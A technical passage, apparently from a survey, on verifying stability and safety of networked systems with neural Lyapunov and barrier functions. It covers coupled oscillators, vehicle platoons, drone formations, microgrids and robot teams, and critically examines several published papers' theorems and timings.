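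The sum couples the oscillators. The coupling strengths μᵢⱼ lie between −0.1 and 0.1, and most are zero. At most two other oscillators influence each oscillator in the sparser of two test networks, and at most three do in the denser one.

### Zubov's equation

The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov found an equation whose solution describes the whole region of attraction. To see where it comes from, add up the squared distance from the target along the trajectory that starts at x:

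V(x) = ∫₀^∞ |x(t)|² dt.

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, prove that V is finite exactly at the states whose trajectories converge to the target. A trajectory that converges comes close to the target in finite time, then converges fast enough that the rest of the integral that defines V is finite. A trajectory that does not converge stays at least some fixed distance from the target, so the integral is infinite. As the starting state approaches the edge of the region of attraction, the time needed to come near the target grows without bound, so V goes to infinity.

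A neural network cannot represent an infinite value. Liu and colleagues therefore train it on W = tanh(αV), with α = 0.1, which compresses the range of V to between 0 and 1. Since V falls at the rate |x|² along a trajectory, the chain rule gives one form of Zubov's equation:

dW/dt = −α(1 + W)|x|²(1 − W).

W is zero at the target, rises to 1 at the edge of the region of attraction and equals 1 everywhere beyond it. The region of attraction is therefore the set of states with W < 1.

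For the single truck with de/dt = −e + e³, Zubov's equation has a simple solution, W = e². The guess V = e² gave dV/dt = −2e²(1 − e²), which is Zubov's equation with 2e² in place of α(1 + W)|x|². W reaches 1 at e = ±1, where the truck's correction reverses, so e² describes the whole region of attraction.

An ordinary decrease condition requires only that V falls, and many functions satisfy it on a small part of the region of attraction. Designers must also choose training states inside the region before they know where it is, because no function can satisfy the condition outside it. Zubov's equation has a solution outside the region, W = 1, which makes both sides zero, so training states can come from a box larger than the region.

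For each oscillator, Liu and colleagues drew 300,000 states from such a box and trained the network to reduce the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. Another term in the loss compares W with values from 3,000 simulated trajectories, and a third keeps W between two multiples of |x|² (compressed in the same way) near the target. Training one network took about 500 seconds on a laptop. In their 2023 paper, Liu and colleagues used a solver to certify 95.6 percent of a single oscillator's region of attraction for μ = 1, compared with 94.2 percent for a sum-of-squares polynomial of degree six. For μ = 3, where the motion is more abrupt, the shares were 85 percent with the network and 71 percent with the polynomial.

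Grüne's training failed when he required a separable function to decrease at an exact rate. That problem does not arise here, because each network solves the equation for a single oscillator without coupling. The solver still has to establish how strong the coupling can be while these functions remain valid certificates.

### A small region around the target

Close to the target, each oscillator is almost linear, and a quadratic function Vᵢ = xᵢᵀPᵢxᵢ is enough. Let Aᵢ be the linear part of its own dynamics, gᵢ the rest, and Gᵢⱼ the coupling term from oscillator j. The matrix Pᵢ solves PᵢAᵢ + AᵢᵀPᵢ = −Qᵢ for a chosen positive definite matrix Qᵢ. Over a small region, dReal then proves that

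‖PᵢDgᵢ‖ ≤ rᵢᵢ and ‖PᵢDGᵢⱼ‖ ≤ rᵢⱼ,

where D stands for the matrix of partial derivatives. Bounding the derivatives avoids dReal's usual trouble near the target. There Dgᵢ is zero while rᵢᵢ is positive, which leaves a margin.

The bounds provide the entries of the matrix Λ in the matrix-form rule:

λᵢᵢ = −λmin(Qᵢ)/λmax(Pᵢ) + 2(rᵢᵢ + Σⱼ rᵢⱼ)/λmin(Pᵢ)

λᵢⱼ = rᵢⱼ/λmin(Pⱼ),

where λmin and λmax are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. If some list p of positive numbers makes every entry of Λp negative, and the ellipses Vᵢ ≤ pᵢ lie where the bounds hold, then the ten ellipses together form a certified region for the network. The published statement of this result has Pᵢ instead of Pⱼ in the second formula, but the proof uses Pⱼ. The difference can matter. With every Qᵢ equal to the identity, λmin(Pᵢ) runs from 0.24 to 1.24 across the ten oscillators, so the printed formula could make an entry five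 times too small.

Suppose all oscillators have μ = 1 and two neighbours each, with coupling strength 0.1 and Qᵢ equal to the identity. If no state variable exceeds 0.1 in size, rᵢᵢ is 0.025 and each rᵢⱼ is 0.016. Each row of Λ then has −0.39 on the diagonal and two other nonzero entries of 0.023. The row sum is −0.34, so a list p of equal entries passes. If the state variables may reach 0.2, the same calculation gives a row sum of +0.01, and this p fails. The region from this step is therefore far smaller than one that extends to about 2.

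Liu and colleagues write that a small enough starting region always passes, which is true of their oscillators because the coupling is a product of two state variables and so shrinks faster than the states themselves. Passing is not guaranteed when the coupling has a linear part, because rᵢⱼ then cannot fall below a fixed value, however small the region. For example, the pair dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 2x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂ + 2x₁ is unstable at every scale. The speed of the truck ahead also enters linearly in a platoon, so this step could fail if the coupling were too strong.

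### Enlarging the region

The region grows by a different argument, which needs no matrix. Choose an outer level vᵢ and an inner level cᵢ for each oscillator. Let fᵢ be its own dynamics, and suppose that

∇Vᵢ · (fᵢ + Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ) ≤ −ε

at every state with cᵢ ≤ Vᵢ ≤ vᵢ, wherever the neighbours are within their own outer levels. No oscillator can then be the first to leave its outer set, so none ever leaves. Each Vᵢ falls to cᵢ within (vᵢ − cᵢ)/ε seconds and stays at or below it. If the levels are 0.3 and 0.1 and ε is 0.02 per second, this takes at most ten seconds.

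Once all ten oscillators are within their inner levels, those levels can serve as the outer levels of another round. Each oscillator's neighbours are now confined to smaller regions and influence it less, so the solver can often prove a further drop. Liu and colleagues repeat these rounds with the quadratic functions to connect larger ellipses to the small ones from the matrix test.

They then repeat the procedure with the neural functions. To connect the two results, the solver must prove that the innermost neural level sets lie inside the largest certified ellipses. The complete proof therefore uses the neural Lyapunov functions to show that the network reaches the ellipses and the quadratic ones to show that it continues to the target.

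### Queries on one or two oscillators

The condition for one oscillator involves only the oscillator and its neighbours, but with three neighbours that still means eight state variables. Liu and colleagues reduce this number by bounding each coupling term separately. For every pair, the solver finds a number gᵢⱼ such that

∇Vᵢ · Gᵢⱼ ≤ gᵢⱼ

for all states of the two oscillators within their outer levels. This query has four variables. The solver then checks

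∇Vᵢ · fᵢ + Σⱼ gᵢⱼ ≤ −ε

between the inner and outer levels of oscillator i, which has only two. A round on the sparser network thus takes at most 20 queries in four variables and ten in two, instead of one query in 20.

For these oscillators, even the four-variable queries can be split. The coupling contributes μᵢⱼxᵢ₁(∂Vᵢ/∂xᵢ₂)xⱼ₂, a product of one factor that depends only on oscillator i and one that depends only on oscillator j. The solver can bound the two factors separately, and the combined bound is just as tight.

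Bounding the pairs separately from the oscillator's own decrease loses precision. The bound gᵢⱼ is the worst case over the whole outer set, but the coupling may be much weaker at the state where the solver checks the decrease. With a quadratic Vᵢ, moving the oscillator halfway to its target cuts the coupling term to a quarter, but the condition still adds the full gᵢⱼ. Adding the worst cases of several neighbours also assumes they all push in the most harmful direction at once.

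In *LyZNet*, a paper on their software tool, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2024) measured how much time splitting saves on a system with ten state variables, using quadratic functions. When each variable could range from −1 to 1, one query for the whole system took 0.19 seconds, and splitting saved almost no time. With a range from −10 to 10, the single query had not finished after 12 hours, while a split into five two-variable subsystems took 2 seconds. A split into ten one-variable subsystems took 4.6 seconds and certified a much smaller level, 3.1 instead of 12.5. A different check on the same ten subsystems recovered the larger level in 23 seconds.

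### What the solver certified

Liu and colleagues began with the level the solver had certified for each oscillator alone. They then multiplied all ten levels by a common factor and used bisection to find the largest factor the solver could prove for the coupled network. The table gives the results, and its fourth column lists the levels, which are the values of W up to which each oscillator may start.

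| Most neighbours per oscillator | Functions | Largest common factor | Certified levels | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Sum of squares | 0.15 | – | – |
| 2 | Neural, 2 layers of 20 | 0.27 | 0.16 to 0.24 | 18,304 s |
| 2 | Neural, 2 layers of 30 | 0.33 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 38,521 s |
| 2 | Neural, 3 layers of 10 | 0.29 | 0.19 to 0.27 | 46,611 s |
| 3 | Sum of squares | 0.09 | – | – |
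| 3 | Neural, 2 layers of 20 | none | none | 2,952 s |
| 3 | Neural, 2 layers of 30 | 0.23 | 0.14 to 0.21 | 35,831 s |
| 3 | Neural, 3 layers of 10 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.20 | 35,736 s |

The times range from 49 minutes to almost 13 hours on a 32-core processor. Most of this time is spent on repetition, since each factor tried in the bisection requires several rounds. Checking the function of one isolated oscillator took about 60 seconds for two layers of 20 neurons, 200 seconds for two layers of 30 and 2,000 seconds for three layers of 10. The three-layer networks took the longest to check despite having the fewest neurons, which suggests that extra layers slow dReal down considerably.

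The neural functions with two layers of 20 neurons certified a region for the sparser network but none for the denser one. This does not mean that the denser network is unstable, since the other two neural architectures and the sum-of-squares polynomials all certified a region for it.

The common factors in the table are a poor measure of how much better the neural functions are, because each factor applies to the levels of a particular function, and the same factor can leave different shares of the area for a steep function and a flat one. The plotted regions are better evidence. For single oscillators, the neural and sum-of-squares regions are about the same size, but in the coupled network the neural regions are clearly larger. The sum-of-squares regions are smaller than those from plain quadratic functions.

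Liu and colleagues suggest that solving the same equation for every oscillator may produce functions whose gains fit together better, though they call this only an intuition. They also shrank all ten levels by the same factor, so different starting proportions could change the comparison.

### How much of the network's region this covers

The solver had certified levels of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for single oscillators, so coupling cut them to a third or less. The loss of volume in 20 dimensions is greater than the loss of area in any one plane. If each of the ten oscillators kept half the area of its separate region, the combined set would keep (1/2)^10 of the original volume, which is less than a thousandth.

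This set covers an unknown fraction of the network's true region of attraction. Zubov's equation describes the whole region of attraction of an isolated oscillator, but nobody solved it for the 20-dimensional network. *Distributed Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Networks* (2025) reports highly accurate estimates for systems with two or three state variables, but describes scaling them to large networks as an unresolved difficulty.

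The coupling is also gentler than its form suggests, because it is proportional to the oscillator's own position. An oscillator at rest in the centre therefore stays there no matter how its neighbours move. Collecting the terms in xᵢ₁ shows that the neighbours only change the stiffness of its spring, by a factor of 1 + Σⱼ μᵢⱼxⱼ₂. A neighbour with xⱼ₂ = 2 and a coupling strength of 0.1 stiffens the spring by 20 percent. But in a platoon or a power grid, a neighbour can push a unit away from its target. The theorems of Liu and colleagues allow pairwise couplings of that kind, but the experiment does not test them. It also includes no outside disturbances and assumes the equations are known exactly.

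### Larger queries and controllers

Single queries can handle harder problems than they could in 2024. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) use ReLU networks as Lyapunov functions and verify each linear piece separately, so the dynamics are the only source of nonlinearity left in the decrease condition. They trained and verified a certificate for an epidemic model with ten coupled state variables in 77 seconds. On the four-variable version, LyZNet did not finish within an hour when it treated the system as a whole. The largest case they tried had ten variables, half as many as the oscillator network. Wei and colleagues, who certified a controlled ring network as a single system, call high-dimensional verification an open challenge.

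High-dimensional systems can be easy to verify when they are polynomial and have simple certificates. In *Formally Verified Physics-Informed Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Liu, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2024) verified a quadratic control Lyapunov function for a chain of six masses, with 12 state variables, in under a second. The certificate holds for all states, not just those in a bounded region.

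That paper mainly extends Zubov's equation to controller design. V becomes the smallest achievable total cost, including the cost of the control action, and the states with W < 1 are exactly those that some control can bring to the target. The gradient of the trained W also gives a controller. Liu and colleagues tested this on one reversed Van der Pol oscillator whose friction the controller can adjust. The solver certified the closed loop up to W = 0.8317. It could prove that some control action makes W fall up to W = 0.8334, which is only slightly higher. The method places no limit on the control action.

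Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, removes another restriction. The quadratic step works only if each subsystem converges exponentially near its target, which excludes dx/dt = −x³, for example. Liu multiplies a verified local function V₀ by a neural correction,

H(x) = V₀(x) · e^(N(x) − N(0)),

where N is the network. H is zero at the target and positive elsewhere whatever the weights are, and it always decreases in some neighbourhood of the target. Liu proves that functions of this form can certify regions that come as close as desired to the whole region of attraction. A solver still has to check the rest of the region for each trained network.

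Both extensions treat one system at a time. The 2024 controller paper leaves limits on control action and vector Lyapunov functions to future work. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues combined controllers with vector Lyapunov functions for discrete-time networks with disturbances.

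## Platoons, drones and microgrids: verifying that disturbances do not grow

In 2025, Zhou and colleagues studied networks that, unlike the ten oscillators, have controllers and outside disturbances. They train a Lyapunov function for each unit while adjusting the neural controllers, then use a verifier to prove scalable input-to-state stability (sISS), whose bounds do not depend on the number of units. An earlier workshop paper by Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Control for Interconnected Systems*, tested the idea only on a platoon.

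The full version covers three kinds of simulated network. The platoon mixes automated and human-driven vehicles, and each vehicle's state is its speed and its gap to the vehicle ahead. A policy trained by reinforcement learning sets the acceleration of the automated vehicles, and a car-following model simulates the human drivers. In the drone formation, a leader flies a fixed path and each follower tracks either the leader or the drone ahead. A drone's state is its position and velocity in three dimensions, and its controller was trained to imitate a classical one. In the microgrid, each inverter has a phase angle, a frequency and a correction signal, and the neural controller adjusts the correction signal.

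### Gains that pass the test by construction

The certificate uses the row-sum form, in which each unit's weights add up to at most 1 − ε and ψ measures the effect of disturbances. Zhou and colleagues train these weights along with the functions. Training adjusts one raw number for each weight. The program replaces negative numbers with zero and then rescales each row to add up to exactly 1 − ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and a truck's raw numbers are 1.2 for itself and 0.6 for the truck ahead. The row adds up to 1.8, so the program halves both numbers to 0.6 and 0.3. Scaling up a row that is too small does no harm, because larger weights only make the inequality easier to satisfy, and the guaranteed bound depends on ε and not on the individual weights.

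The small-gain condition therefore holds throughout training, and the verifier has only two inequalities to check for each unit. The first keeps Vᵢ between two increasing functions of the distance from the target and involves only the unit's own state. The second is the row-sum inequality, which also involves the neighbours and the disturbance. It has five variables for a vehicle that reacts only to the one ahead, at least 12 for a drone that follows another, and at least nine for an inverter with two neighbours.

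Each function has the form Vᵢ(x) = φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(x*), where φᵢ is a neural network, so it is zero at the target x* for any weights. It could still be negative elsewhere, so the verifier must also check the lower bound.

### Tuning the controller and the certificate together

The training loss has three parts. Two penalise violations of the two inequalities, and the third penalises any difference between the new controller's actions and the original controller's. Training can therefore repair a violation by changing either V or the controller, but the third part discourages unnecessary changes to the controller. A final step clips each action to the permitted range.

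The controllers and functions are three-layer networks with 64 ReLU units per hidden layer. The initial dataset has 30,000 pairs of successive states, with 80 percent used for training and the rest for validation. When the verifier finds a violation, the program adds 20 copies of it with random noise to the training data, so that the next round corrects the area around the violation and not just a single point. The platoon passed verification after two rounds of training, the drones after three and the microgrid after six.

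### The margin for an imperfect model

The row-sum inequality includes a margin δ for the surrogate model's error, and a controller makes this margin larger, because its action changes along with the state. The allowance for the space between grid points becomes

½(L_true + L_surrogate)(1 + L_π)|Δ|,

where |Δ| is the diagonal of a grid cell and L_π the controller's Lipschitz constant.

Zhou and colleagues take L_true as known from physics. They compute upper bounds on the constants of the surrogate and V with a program designed for neural networks. They also assume that the controller has a finite constant. They do not report the values of these constants, the margins or the grid spacing.

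The bound requires a very fine grid, as a rough calculation shows. If each of a vehicle's five variables is scaled to run from −1 to 1, and the constants L_true, L_surrogate and L_π all equal 1, the allowance for the space between grid points is 2|Δ|. Keeping this allowance down to 0.01 takes about 900 points per axis, or nearly 6 × 10¹⁴ in all. A grid of 30,000 points, the size of the initial training set, has fewer than eight per axis and an allowance of about 1.3, which is more than the distance from the target to the side of the region.

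Engineers could reduce this effort by training a network to learn only the parts of the dynamics they do not already know. The gap between two vehicles changes at a rate equal to the difference in their speeds, so the network does not have to learn that. It would have to learn the human driver's reaction, which depends on three variables. Errors in the learned reaction matter less because its effect is multiplied by the short time step.

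The margin δ also makes the published condition fail when a unit and its neighbours are all at their targets and no disturbance acts. The right-hand side of the inequality is then −δ, but the left-hand side is a value of V, which cannot be negative. This happens for every positive δ, even if the surrogate is perfect at that state.

A small change repairs the theorem. Let the surrogate satisfy the inequality without a margin, and treat the model error as one more disturbance. If η stands for L_V times the model error, the largest value in the network obeys

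Mₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ε)Mₖ + ψd + η,

and settles at or below (ψd + η)/ε. With ε = 0.1, the model error adds 10η to the ceiling, however many units there are. The network then no longer provably converges to its target when the disturbances stop, but only to a neighbourhood whose size depends on the quality of the model.

### Three ways to save work

Zhou and colleagues prove three theorems that reduce the number of checks.

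**Symmetric units.** Two units are structurally equivalent if the network can be rearranged so that one takes the other's place while all neighbours and dynamics still match. For example, all the units in a ring of identical units are equivalent, and so are all the outer units in a star, where each is connected only to the hub. If equivalent units share a controller and the network has a certificate, then it has one in which equivalent units also share a function. The verifier then checks one unit from each group of equivalent units.

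If the outer units of a star have different functions, the proof constructs a certificate that gives them all the same function. Moving each function one place round the star produces another certificate, because the network looks the same as before. Repeating the move puts every function at every outer unit in turn, and each outer unit is then given the largest of these functions at each state. These maxima also form a certificate, because whichever function is largest after a step satisfies its own inequality, and that inequality remains true when larger functions replace those on the right-hand side.

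The row of weights in this argument can vary with the state. The row-sum proof allows that, but training searches for one fixed row, and the theorem does not guarantee that a shared function with fixed weights exists.

**Parameter ranges.** If the next state is affine in some unknown parameters and V is convex, checking the corners of the parameter range verifies the whole range, as explained in the section on trucks and drones. Zhou and colleagues apply this by refitting only the last layer of the surrogate for each new vehicle or driver, so the next state depends linearly on the refitted weights. They take the weights from several data sets and verify the corners of their convex hull. New weights inside the hull then need no further check.

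This works best with only a few parameters. A last layer with 64 inputs and two outputs has 128 weights, and the hull of 100 points in 128 dimensions has no volume, so newly fitted weights would almost never lie inside it. The experiments do not test this theorem, and the ordinary ReLU networks they use for V are not convex in general.

If new units join a verified network without influencing the existing ones, only the new units need checking, because the old inequalities still hold. A truck that joins the tail of a platoon meets this condition if every truck reacts only to vehicles ahead. It does not if the trucks also react to the vehicle behind, because the former last truck then has a new neighbour. A new inverter also fails the condition, because power flows in both directions. To keep the bounds independent of network size, every addition must use the same ε, the same ψ and the same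 upper and lower bounds on V.

### Which theorem reaches fifty vehicles

Zhou and colleagues attribute their large tests to the theorem on symmetric units and to their transfer theorem. But the transfer theorem requires a one-to-one map from the new system into the verified one, so it can't extend a result from ten vehicles to 50.

Even among smaller systems, the theorem covers very few, because the map must send each unit's neighbours exactly to the neighbours of the matching unit. If each vehicle reacts only to the one ahead, the new column can only be the front part of the verified one. If influence runs both ways through a connected network, the new system can only be the verified system with its units renamed.

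The paper also gives an algorithm for reducing a large network to the units that still need checking. It uses the map in the opposite direction, finding copies of verified systems inside the large network and excluding their units. This is sound because all the neighbours of the excluded units lie inside the copy. But the only copy of a verified ten-vehicle column inside a 50-vehicle column is the front ten, so 40 vehicles still need checking.

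The theorem on symmetric units does not help with these 40. Any reshuffling that preserves the connections must leave the front vehicle in place, since it is the only one with nobody ahead. The second vehicle must then stay too, and so on down the column. A two-way line of 50 identical inverters can be reversed, but this only reduces the 50 inverters to 25 classes.

The theorem on added units means that each vehicle joining the tail of a platoon needs one local check. If an automated vehicle joins behind another automated vehicle, and the verifier has already proved the inequality for such a pair with the same functions, controllers and weights, the new check is the same inequality with the vehicles renamed, so it needs no new proof. A mixed platoon has at most four kinds of pair, plus the front vehicle. Once the verifier has checked these, the proof holds for a platoon of any length.

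For two-way networks, the row-sum theorem is enough. It requires every unit's inequality to hold, and one proof covers all units whose neighbourhoods look alike. The transfer theorem should have been stated this way. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, January 2026) still used the one-to-one map while describing transfer to larger systems. Later that year, Zhou and colleagues' work on delayed messages replaced it with a separate map for each neighbourhood, which makes such a transfer possible.

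### What the timings measure

The first timing test compares the reduced procedure with retraining and verifying every unit. Training and verification together had a four-hour limit, and the times are averages over three runs.

| Network | Units | Every unit, total | Reduced, training | Reduced, verification | Reduced, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon | 10 | 1,773 s | 1,066 s | 41 s | 1,108 s |
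| Platoon | 50 | over 4 h | 1,072 s | 47 s | 1,108 s |
| Drones | 6 | over 4 h | 411 s | 785 s | 1,200 s |
| Drones | 20 | over 4 h | 414 s | 791 s | 1,210 s |
| Microgrid | 10 | over 4 h | 392 s | 521 s | 920 s |
| Microgrid | 50 | over 4 h | 436 s | 614 s | 1,051 s |

The paper reports a total of 1,108 seconds for training and verification with 50 vehicles, nearly all of it training, though its text gives this as the verification time alone. The separate training and verification times add up to 1,119 seconds, so the reported total may be a copy of the entry for ten vehicles.

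The reduced procedure takes about as long for 50 units as for ten because it checks the same few inequalities in both cases. By the same logic, 5,000 vehicles would take no longer. Verification time depends more on the number of variables in each local query. The platoon, which has the smallest queries, took under a minute to verify, while the drones and inverters took between 9 and 13 minutes.

Checking every unit also uses local queries, but the time it took grew faster than the number of vehicles. Ten vehicles took 1,773 seconds. At a proportional rate, 50 vehicles would have taken about 2.5 hours, but that run exceeded the four-hour limit. One possible reason is that a single violation anywhere in the network sends all the units back for another round of training.

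In the second timing test, Zhou and colleagues attached new units to a network they had already verified. They compared retraining everything with keeping the old controllers and training only locally.

| | Platoon, 5 + 5 vehicles | Drones, 3 + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain everything: training | 1,632 s | 200 s |
| Retrain everything: verification | 236 s | 505 s |
| Retrain everything: total | 1,868 s | 706 s |
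| Reuse: training | 1,592 s | 251 s |
| Reuse: verification | 61 s | 108 s |
| Reuse: total | 1,653 s | 360 s |

Reuse cut verification time by about three quarters in both networks. Total time fell by 49 percent for the drones but only 12 percent for the platoon, where reuse hardly shortened training, which takes up most of the time. The test does not include the microgrid, and the theorem would not apply to it.

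### Do the disturbances shrink?

Zhou and colleagues tested the controllers by applying a regular wave in speed to the platoon, with a period of 15 seconds and an amplitude of 4 or 7 metres per second. The larger wave requires accelerating and braking at up to 2.9 metres per second squared, which is fairly hard braking. For each follower, they divided its speed error over the whole run by that of the vehicle ahead. The table gives the largest ratio in the platoon. "Compositional ISS" refers to NeurISS, the method of Zhang and colleagues.

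| Controller | 4 m/s | 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0011 | 4.6056 |
| Compositional ISS | 0.9954 | 1.1157 |
| Verified sISS | 0.9931 | 0.9932 |

Under the smaller wave, the three controllers perform almost equally. Even if every pair of vehicles had the original controller's ratio of 1.0011, the wave would grow by only 1 percent over ten vehicles. Under the larger wave, the controllers differ clearly. A ratio of 1.1157 per vehicle would triple the wave over ten vehicles, and with the original controller at least one follower's error is more than four times that of the vehicle ahead. The new controller behaves almost identically under both waves.

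These simulations cover one frequency, and the ratio is not the quantity that the certificate bounds. In *Sufficient Conditions for String Stability*, Karafyllis, Theodosis and Papageorgiou (2025) call a column string stable if the effect of disturbances entering at its ends has a bound that does not depend on its length. When influence runs only from front to back, it is enough that each unit passes on no more than it receives, so a ratio of 1 is allowed, but this must hold for every possible input and not just for one wave.

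sISS also covers disturbances that act on every unit, and a ratio of 1 is then too high. Take the linear column that Karafyllis and colleagues use as an example,

dxᵢ/dt = axᵢ₋₁ − kxᵢ,

whose ratio is at most a/k for positive a and k. If a = k and a constant push d acts on every unit, each unit settles d/k further from its target than the one ahead, so the error at the fiftieth is 50d/k. If a/k is 0.9932, the errors do have a common ceiling, but it is 147 times the effect of a single push. A ratio just below 1 is therefore weak evidence of a useful sISS bound.

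### A steady speed that breaks the certificate

For slow waves, any controller that keeps the gap bounded will have a ratio close to 1. If the vehicle ahead permanently speeds up by 1 metre per second, the follower must eventually do the same, or the gap will grow forever.

To illustrate the row-sum condition, suppose each vehicle gives weight 0.6 to itself and 0.3 to the vehicle ahead, and only the front of the column is disturbed. Each vehicle's largest value is then at most 0.3/(1 − 0.6) = 0.75 times that of the vehicle ahead, so less than 6 percent remains after ten vehicles. However, a lasting change in the leader's speed still reaches every vehicle at full strength.

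The contradiction already appears with two vehicles. In the published platoon model, the target is a fixed gap and a fixed speed. If two identical vehicles with the same function V drive one behind the other at 1 metre per second above the target speed, each at the gap it normally keeps at that speed, and no disturbance acts, then neither state changes and both vehicles have the same positive value V. The condition then requires V ≤ (1 − ε)V, which is false. The same happens at 1 centimetre per second above the target, so using a smaller region around the target does not remove the contradiction. A controller without a steady gap does not remove it either, because a follower whose gap stays bounded still has the same average speed as the vehicle ahead.

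Therefore, no shared certificate can satisfy the published condition for this platoon, with or without the margin for model error. The reported verification must have used a weaker inequality or a setup that differs from the published equations. This does not affect the simulated ratios, but it makes them the main evidence that the platoon damps disturbances.

A different choice of state would avoid the problem. Each vehicle is assigned a slot that moves at an agreed speed, and its position is measured from that slot. A vehicle can then return to its slot even if the vehicle ahead is out of place, and the effect of an error can shrink as it travels down the column. The drawback is that every vehicle must have the agreed speed and receive any change to it. The inverters do not have this difficulty in the same form, because their controllers measure the phase angle itself and can bring it back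 to its target.

### Staying inside the verified region

Zhou and colleagues verify their inequalities on a bounded region, but their 2025 proof applies them at every step without showing that the trajectories stay there. If a vehicle leaves the region, the proof does not cover its next step.

The missing argument is short. Choose a level c such that every state with Vᵢ ≤ c lies inside unit i's region. If all values are at or below c, the next ones are at most (1 − ε)c + ψd, which is again at or below c as long as

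c ≥ ψd/ε.

With ε = 0.1 and ψ = 1, a disturbance of up to 0.2 needs a level of at least 2. If only levels up to 1.5 fit in the region, the certificate covers disturbances up to 0.15. The function must also exceed c everywhere outside the region, or a single step could carry a unit to an unverified state where the function is low. Zhou and colleagues included the condition on the level in their 2026 proof. The 2025 paper does not report the regions or the values of ψ and ε, so it is unclear whether a certificate would cover the 7-metre-per-second wave.

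### Human drivers and slow engines

Human-driven vehicles must also satisfy the row-sum inequality, although no controller can change how they react. An automated vehicle can compensate for some amplification by the driver ahead of it, because the two kinds of vehicle have different functions and training can adjust their relative sizes. But if one human driver follows another and both share a function, the simulated driver has to damp disturbances without help. Real drivers often fail to damp them, which is one cause of stop-and-go traffic.

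Reusing certificates also requires identical units. Trucks differ in weight and brakes. The theorem on parameter ranges could cover such differences, but it is the only theorem the experiments do not test.

The true dynamics in all three tests are simulated. The margin, where it applies, covers the difference between the surrogate and the simulator, but not between the simulator and a real road or power grid. In the platoon model, an automated vehicle reaches its commanded acceleration instantly. A real engine takes time to respond, and this delay alone can make a column string unstable, as the first section showed for a simple controller.

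## Teams of robots and vehicles: proving collision avoidance as well as arrival

Vehicles can still collide when their errors are bounded. If the target gap is 15 metres, a certificate that allows a gap error of 20 metres allows a crash. Ruling out crashes requires barrier functions, and for robots crossing a warehouse floor, these must also account for changing neighbours. A robot may meet dozens of others for a few seconds each, while a truck in a platoon follows the same vehicle for the whole trip.

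One research group trains a barrier function on eight robots and runs it on a thousand without verifying it. Another runs a verifier on barrier and Lyapunov functions together, but for much smaller teams. Both reverse the sign convention used so far, so h is positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones, and the barrier condition is dh/dt ≥ −α(h).

### A barrier function for whatever a robot can see

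*Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) began the learned approach. It gives each robot a function hᵢ of its own state and the states of the robots within its observation radius. The function must be zero or positive at every permitted starting state and negative whenever another robot is too close, and it must satisfy the barrier condition wherever it isn't negative. If this holds for every robot, no hᵢ can fall below zero, so no two robots collide. The smallest of the hᵢ is then a barrier function for the whole team.

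The rate dhᵢ/dt depends on both the robot's own action and its neighbours' motion. Qin and colleagues therefore compare the conditions to a contract that protects each robot only if the others keep to it.

A neural network normally takes a fixed number of inputs, but the number of visible robots changes. Qin and colleagues use the same layer to turn each neighbour's state into a list of features, then keep only the largest value of each feature across all neighbours. Two neighbours with features (0.2, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.1) give (0.5, 0.9) in either order, and a third neighbour would not make the list longer.

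The networks were trained on eight drones and copied to as many as 1,024. During the tests, each drone corrected its action whenever the learned barrier condition failed, which happened on up to 17 percent of steps. With 1,024 drones in a maze, the safety rate was 99.56 percent with these corrections and 97.41 percent without them. This rate is the average share of time a drone spends at a safe distance, so even with corrections, four or five of the 1,024 drones were too close to something at a typical moment.

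Qin and colleagues write that they cannot guarantee complete safety, because the conditions may fail at states outside the training data. They prove a statistical bound on how often trajectories violate the conditions, but it applies only to trajectories from the same distribution as the training data, and a new controller changes that distribution. They therefore collect fresh data with each updated controller until the changes become small.

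### When a neighbour appears

A robot's list of neighbours changes instantly, and the value of hᵢ may change with it. Suppose two robots first detect each other at 0.5 metres, must stay 0.1 metres apart, and can together reduce their closing speed by 1 metre per second every second. At a closing speed of 1 metre per second, they need 0.5 metres to stop and have only 0.4. If h measures the spare stopping distance, it is −0.1 as soon as they detect each other. Until then, neither robot had detected the other, h was positive for both, and the barrier condition held, yet the robots will collide.

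Qin and colleagues note that hᵢ may not have an ordinary derivative when the list changes, and rely instead on a theory of generalised gradients. That theory covers kinks, where a continuous function abruptly changes slope, but not jumps, which their network can produce when a new neighbour has the largest value of some feature.

Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, rule out jumps by definition. In their graph control barrier function, a neighbour at or beyond the sensing radius must have no effect on the value of h, and the gradient of h with respect to that neighbour's state must be zero. When a neighbour crosses the radius, h then has the same value and the same slope before and after. (The published proof states that the slope is zero at that moment. This is wrong in general, because the robot may be approaching someone else, but the proof only needs the two slopes to agree.)

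These conditions limit how fast the two robots in the example can approach each other. If h is positive for a robot alone on the floor, it must still be positive when another comes into view, so the two must be able to stop in time from that distance. They have 0.4 metres in which to stop, so they can approach each other at no more than 0.89 metres per second. Zhang, So and colleagues assume more generally that the sensing radius is large enough for a robot to stay safe once it has seen an obstacle.

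Their trained network meets the two conditions only approximately. It encodes each neighbour separately and adds up the results with attention weights. These weights come from a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each neighbour and divides by the total, so no weight is ever exactly zero. Zhang, So and colleagues observed that the weights approach zero near the sensing radius, although the training does not enforce this. One could enforce the conditions exactly by multiplying each exponential by (1 − d²/R²)² inside the sensing radius and by zero outside it, where d is the distance to the neighbour and R is the radius. Adding 1 to the total would avoid division by zero. The conditions would then hold for any network parameters, because the factor and its slope are both zero at d = R.

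The theorem covers encounters between robots, but in general not encounters with obstacles that a robot senses by laser. The proof that the list changes only at the sensing radius assumes that neighbours move continuously, as other robots do. But obstacles enter the graph as the points where laser beams hit them. When a beam slides off the edge of a pillar, its hit point disappears or moves to the wall behind. This can happen well inside the radius, so h can jump.

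### One theorem for every team size

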